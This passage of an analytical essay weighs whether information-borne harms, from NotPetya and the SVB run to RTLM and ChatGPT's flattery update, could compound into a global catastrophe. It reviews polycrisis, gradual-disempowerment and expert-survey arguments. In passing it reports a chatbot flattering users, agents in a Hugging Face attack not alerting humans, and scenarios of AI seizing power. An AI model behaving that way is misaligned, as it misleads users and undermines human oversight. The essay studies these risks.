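| ChatGPT's flattery | Approval of users' bad ideas | A chatbot update | 500 million weekly users | Two days to release, about four in general use | Unknown | OpenAI restored the previous version | The model, but not what users had done on its advice |
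| Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) | News that depositors were leaving | Announcements, tweets and private contacts | Holders of $166 billion in deposits | $42 billion in about eight hours | About $20 billion for the insurance fund | Closure and a government guarantee | Deposits, but not the bank |

Even added together, the losses are far too small to be a catastrophe. The usual figure for NotPetya and the highest figures for CrowdStrike and SVB come to about $35 billion. All three would have to happen about 280 times, or once every 13 days for ten years, to cost ten trillion dollars. The deaths attributed to RTLM, plus every death in the Myanmar campaign, come to 0.6 percent of ten million. Harms like these could produce a catastrophe only if they worsened one another or some other danger.

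### What the cases share

Often the technology was in wide use before anybody had dealt with its danger. Millions of people in Myanmar joined Facebook while it had two reviewers who spoke Burmese, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' approval before it tested for flattery. In other cases people knew about the danger and did too little. Economists had explained bank runs forty years before SVB failed, and radio propaganda existed long before the Rwandan genocide in 1994. Researchers built the laboratory worms, by contrast, to study the danger in advance.

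Trust also helped the harm spread. Computers installed CrowdStrike's file automatically, and many Rwandans had first tuned in to RTLM for the music. But harm can spread without trust. A worm needs only a security flaw, and American voters moved slightly towards a candidate they opposed even though they knew an AI was trying to persuade them.

The most common feature of these cases is dependence on one shared component, such as a tax program, a radio station, a bank or a language model. This dependence is a poor predictor of harm, because companies regularly send trusted updates to millions of machines and nearly all of those updates are harmless. A list of disasters cannot show how much a shared component raises the risk, because it leaves out every shared component that worked.

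The recipients' circumstances explain more of the damage. RTLM's listeners had militias to join, SVB's depositors had balances far above the insured limit, and OpenAI's agents had tasks they could not solve. If the deposits had been insured or the tasks solvable, the same messages would probably have done much less damage.

### Where they differ

The GRU's hackers and RTLM's broadcasters meant to do harm, while CrowdStrike and OpenAI made mistakes. SVB's depositors were only protecting their money. Intent matters for defence because staged release catches accidents better than attacks.

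*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts AI dangers along seven dimensions, one of which is intent. Another is whether harm follows a straight path from its cause or comes from several small failures that interact. The CrowdStrike outage is a good example of the second kind, because several small errors had to coincide. The paper also separates first-order effects from second-order ones, such as political instability after mass unemployment. The harm in the seven cases is mostly first-order. The main measured exception is the profit lost by customers of NotPetya's victims, and the harm did not spread beyond them.

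Most of the cases spread mainly by broadcast, and only the worms relied on contagion from the start. The bank run fits neither description well. Depositors had a reason to withdraw their money even if nobody persuaded them to, and switching off a source would not have helped them.

Machines and people also recover differently. Somebody has to restore a crashed computer, whereas opinions tend to drift back without any help.

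Deaths and financial losses are hard to compare, but Bostrom and Cirkovic's yardstick implies a rough rate of one million dollars per death, since it treats ten million deaths and ten trillion dollars in losses as equally catastrophic. At that rate, RTLM's 50,000 deaths amount to $50 billion, more than the combined losses from NotPetya, CrowdStrike and SVB. American regulators value a life at several times that amount, which would widen the gap.

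### The loss of shared truth

Herb Lin (2019), the security analyst who has also written about AI and nuclear escalation, goes further than calling false information an aggravating factor. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists he describes online information warfare as "an existential threat in its own right". With details from GZERO Media's *The Fake News Atom Bomb*, which summarises the article, his argument can be set out like this:

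1. Democratic self-government depends on people who accept common standards of logic and evidence.
2. Information warfare floods them with falsehoods, and people who regularly consume these lose confidence in institutions and in the information institutions provide.
3. Taken far enough, this destroys the common standards around the world.
4. Civilisation as we know it cannot survive without them.

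Information warfare could therefore end that civilisation, even without a nuclear war. In an interview published by CIO, Lin ranks the end of the rational life that began with the Enlightenment as a greater threat than physical destruction.

The persuasion experiments support part of the second premise, since false claims changed opinions about as well as true ones. There is far too little evidence for the third premise, which requires a lasting worldwide change, and most of the measured effects faded.

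Repetition could keep an effect alive, but a simple model puts a ceiling on it. If a campaign adds a fixed shift every month and people keep a fixed share of the shift they already had, then

lasting shift = monthly shift ÷ (1 − share kept)

If a campaign adds 12 points each month and 40 percent of the shift in opinion lasts to the next month, the total shift levels off at about 20 points. Three months after the campaign stops, about one point is left. Real shifts in opinion fade more slowly after the first month, so the ceiling should be somewhat higher. Still, a permanent change would require a campaign that never ended, and probably one without much opposition. A government that controls the media might manage that in its own country, but doing it worldwide would be much harder.

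The experiments also measured opinions about candidates and policies, not standards of evidence. Two people can disagree about a tax while both accept the official figures. Testing the third premise would take repeated surveys in many countries to measure whether opposing groups still accept the same basic facts and would change their minds for the same reasons. Kokotajlo's forecast was milder. He expected collective judgement to get worse, but not massively.

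### Making other dangers worse

A weaker claim, that corrupted information makes other catastrophes more likely, is easier to defend. Around 2018, Lin himself called corrupted information a "force multiplier", because societies can't agree on how to handle nuclear weapons or climate change if they can't agree on the facts. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) develops this into a general argument about AI. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A risk factor is anything that makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, such as a war between great powers.

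1. Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change could each destroy humanity's long-term potential.
2. The chance of this depends on how well governments and the public make decisions and cooperate.
3. Present AI makes them worse at both. Recommendation systems reward anger and division, fakes make true evidence easier to dismiss, and rivalry over AI takes attention and money from other problems.

Therefore present AI raises the risk of an existential catastrophe, without any need for a machine as intelligent as a person.

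Their main example is COVID-19, when false claims about vaccines and masks spread on social media while governments needed the public's cooperation. The third step is the weak one, because AI also helps people answer questions, detect attacks and develop medicines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they do not try to assess the net effect, so the argument supports only the conclusion that AI could raise the risk, which is roughly how they put it.

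Of the seven cases, RTLM comes closest to being a measured risk factor. By the estimate based on Rwanda's hills, it raised the number of participants in a genocide already under way by about 11 percent. How much an increase of this size matters depends on the danger it multiplies. If a catastrophe had a yearly chance of one in 100, raising that chance by 11 percent would add about as much risk as a new hazard with a yearly chance of one in 900. Nobody knows whether AI changes the risk of nuclear war or pandemics by this much, or whether it raises or lowers that risk.

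### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

The philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks what happens if many AI harms arrive together. He sets aside sudden superintelligence and assumes a world in which many governments and companies hold power and people can still keep up with change. His argument has three parts, which he names HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE:

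1. AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. These will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The seven cases support the first part, at least for harms from information technology in general. For the second part, Bales proposes that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can produce unrest and a weaker state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience. Rich people may be able to pay to avoid the problems and so have little reason to fix them. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

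Exhaustion is the easiest of these to illustrate with numbers. Imagine a region with 1,000 spare hospital beds and two emergencies that each need 800. If they come a year apart, every patient gets a bed. If they come in the same week, 600 patients go without. If each emergency needed only 400 beds, there would be enough even in the same week, so whether the emergencies make each other worse depends on how much spare capacity is left. Bales points out that COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.

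A related argument doesn't need simultaneous emergencies. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, observes that if a system needs all of its parts to work, and part *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, then

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − Fₙ)

A system that needs all its parts to work fails 9.6 percent of the time if it has ten parts that each have a 1 percent chance of failing, and 63 percent of the time if it has 100. His example is a modern farm, which may depend on satellites, remote servers and ordering software, while an older farm relied on a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. He suggests that if such dependence keeps growing, a collapse eventually becomes almost certain.

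Backups make failure much less likely. If each of the 100 parts has a substitute that also fails 1 percent of the time, independently, the system fails only about 1 percent of the time. Manheim acknowledges that engineers have deliberately made computer networks robust and that organisations can make up for fragile technology. But he worries that organisations prepare only for the failures they expect, and that people forget how to work without the machines. Maersk's staff could still use paper in 2017, but it is unclear whether their successors could.

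The cases give mixed evidence on whether different harms worsen one another. In Rwanda, radio, militias and a civil war clearly made one another worse. NotPetya's indirect victims coped because other suppliers and banks were working normally. That fits the argument, which implies that a society with spare capacity can absorb such harm, but it isn't evidence that the capacity will run out. None of the seven cases shows AI harms wearing down a whole society's ability to respond.

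The third part is the most speculative, as Bales says. He describes three possible endings: a few people or states gain lasting control, competing AI systems run society badly, or AI systems seize power from a weakened society. Some interactions also reduce harm. He concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents others, but he concentrates on how things could go wrong. He claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and the evidence is enough to support that.

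### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control without an attack, a lie or even a crisis. Douglas also wrote the essay on chatbot personas as parasites.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, ideas and consent.
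2. AI will replace more and more of these contributions, because organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and strikes, boycotts and votes will lose much of their force.
4. By then people will lack the influence to reverse the change.

Therefore humanity could permanently lose its say over the future through a series of steps that each looked sensible.

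The argument describes a coordination failure. A company that refuses to use AI loses business to one that does, even if both would prefer that neither had to use it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Institutions might go on serving people out of law, habit or conviction, as governments already do for citizens who are too old or ill to work. But those citizens have relatives who vote and pay taxes, so the example is weak evidence. A partial test would be to compare how well states that live on oil revenue and states that depend on taxes respond to what their citizens want.

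Customers still had influence over OpenAI in the ChatGPT flattery case. The company withdrew the update within days because users complained, and it later restored GPT-4o because other users wanted it back. But the flattery came partly from training on users' own approval. Bales warns that AI systems may pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of what people actually want, and training on thumbs-up ratings is a small version of this problem. The Hugging Face attack is slightly worrying too, because none of the agents is known to have told a human what was going on. Neither case tests the long-run claim, which is about a world where AI does most of the work.

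### From a cyberattack to a failed emergency response

Arguments about interaction are easier to judge one step at a time. The following chain starts with a cyberattack and ends with a global catastrophe.

| Link | Observed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops many machines at once | Yes | NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage |
| Emergency services lose phones, records or dispatch systems | In part | Slammer disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call service. NotPetya stopped phones, but at a port |
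| Staff have no adequate substitute | In part | Heritage Valley's hospitals lost important computers for about a week. Maersk's staff used paper |
| A major disaster is under way at the same time | Not together with the earlier links | COVID-19 strained hospitals without needing a cyberattack |
| People die because help comes late | No known deaths in these cases | The US government called the Heritage Valley disruption a threat to public health |
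| Deaths reach ten million | No | None |

Each of the first three links has happened somewhere, but in different places and years, so these partial observations do not form one observed chain. WannaCry's disruption of British hospitals came fairly close to the middle of the chain. It cost the health service £92 million, according to Bales, which is serious but very far from the last row.

Ordinary emergencies would not be enough for the chain to reach the yardstick of ten million deaths. Suppose a country of 100 million people has 30,000 life-threatening emergencies a day, and losing communications kills an extra 5 percent of those patients (both figures are invented). The outage would cause 1,500 extra deaths a day, or 4,500 in three days. Reaching ten million would take 18 years, or nearly three months if the outage hit the whole world. So the chain reaches the yardstick only if the disaster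 in the fourth row is enormous, such as a severe pandemic or a war, and lost communications make it much deadlier. The cyberattack would then be a risk factor of the kind Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe.

The low odds of an outage coinciding with a major disaster protect against accidents more than against attacks. If a major disaster is under way 1 percent of the time, an accidental outage has about one chance in 100 of starting during one, but an attacker can wait for a disaster or cause one.

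Lin told CIO that attacks on the energy grid, one part of this chain, were a serious concern but "very hard to do, if not impossible". The Bulletin was more worried that sabotage of financial and power networks could provoke a military response, possibly with nuclear weapons. Such a response could cause ten million deaths more directly than failed ambulance calls could.

### Repair, cancellation, distrust and interruption

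The best reason to doubt that the harms will accumulate is that societies repair damage and learn from it, as CrowdStrike and its customers did after the outage. But whether repairs keep up depends on how often the harms occur. If a repair team needs ten days to clear up each attack, it can handle one a month, but with one a week it falls further and further behind. Cheap AI attacks could come often enough that some organisations that now keep up would fall behind, though AI could also shorten the repairs.

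Some harms can also cancel out, as when two campaigns use equally persuasive AIs and each wins back most of the votes the other gained. But if both campaigns spread falsehoods, voters on both sides may end up trusting the news less, even if the election result hardly changes.

Distrust limits persuasion, and ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. A public that expects fakes should also be harder to fool. But distrust also makes people doubt what is true. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the "liar's dividend", in which a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake. A population that believed no warnings wouldn't be fooled by a false missile alert, but it would also ignore warnings of a real attack. People need to be able to tell real from fake, and general suspicion doesn't give them that ability.

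The last reply is that a harm stops spreading when somebody interrupts its channel. This works best when one company controls the source, as CrowdStrike and OpenAI did, and least well against an open-weight model running on stolen machines. Interrupting a channel can also cut people off from help, because they use the same phones and websites to get it, and it doesn't repair damage already done.

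Together, these replies make it seem unlikely that ordinary harm spread through information would grow into a global catastrophe in a society with working institutions and some spare capacity. They are weaker for a society already at war or in a pandemic, where repair crews are busy and people have good reasons to be frightened.

### What 272 experts expected

Expert opinion is more pessimistic than the record. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished.

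For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a world that adds no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world that takes pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity in the first world:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm with no new measures | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
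|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new measures were taken. They still gave all 24 at least a 5 percent chance if pragmatic measures were taken.

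Saeri and colleagues set lower thresholds for "catastrophic" than Bostrom and Cirkovic did, at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses rather than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion. They had first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already seemed to cost more than that each year. An event ten times as costly as NotPetya would meet the new threshold. Some outcomes that nobody can quantify, such as a global loss of privacy, would also count as catastrophic.

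The "weapons and cyberattacks" category is also broad. It includes biological and nuclear weapons, so the 21 percent is not the chance of a catastrophic computer worm. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate risk, which 22 percent of the experts chose as one of their three main concerns.

The study collected no data on how the risks were related, so its estimates can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading one into it. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. If they all came true in the same circumstances and not otherwise, it would be 10 percent. The missing data also means the study can't test Bales's claim that harms interact.

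There are good reasons to think the percentages are too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which would allow a true figure of 2 percent where the experts said 20 percent.

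The ranking may be more reliable than the percentages, though the top five severity scores are so close (3.44 to 3.49 out of 5) that their order means little. The experts agreed more on who is exposed, judging users and the general public most vulnerable. They judged AI developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks.

All the answers predate the Toronto worm and the attack on Hugging Face. Asking the same experts again would show how much those events changed their minds. It would be even more useful to ask them how likely two of these risks are to cause a catastrophe together, because most of the arguments depend on that probability.
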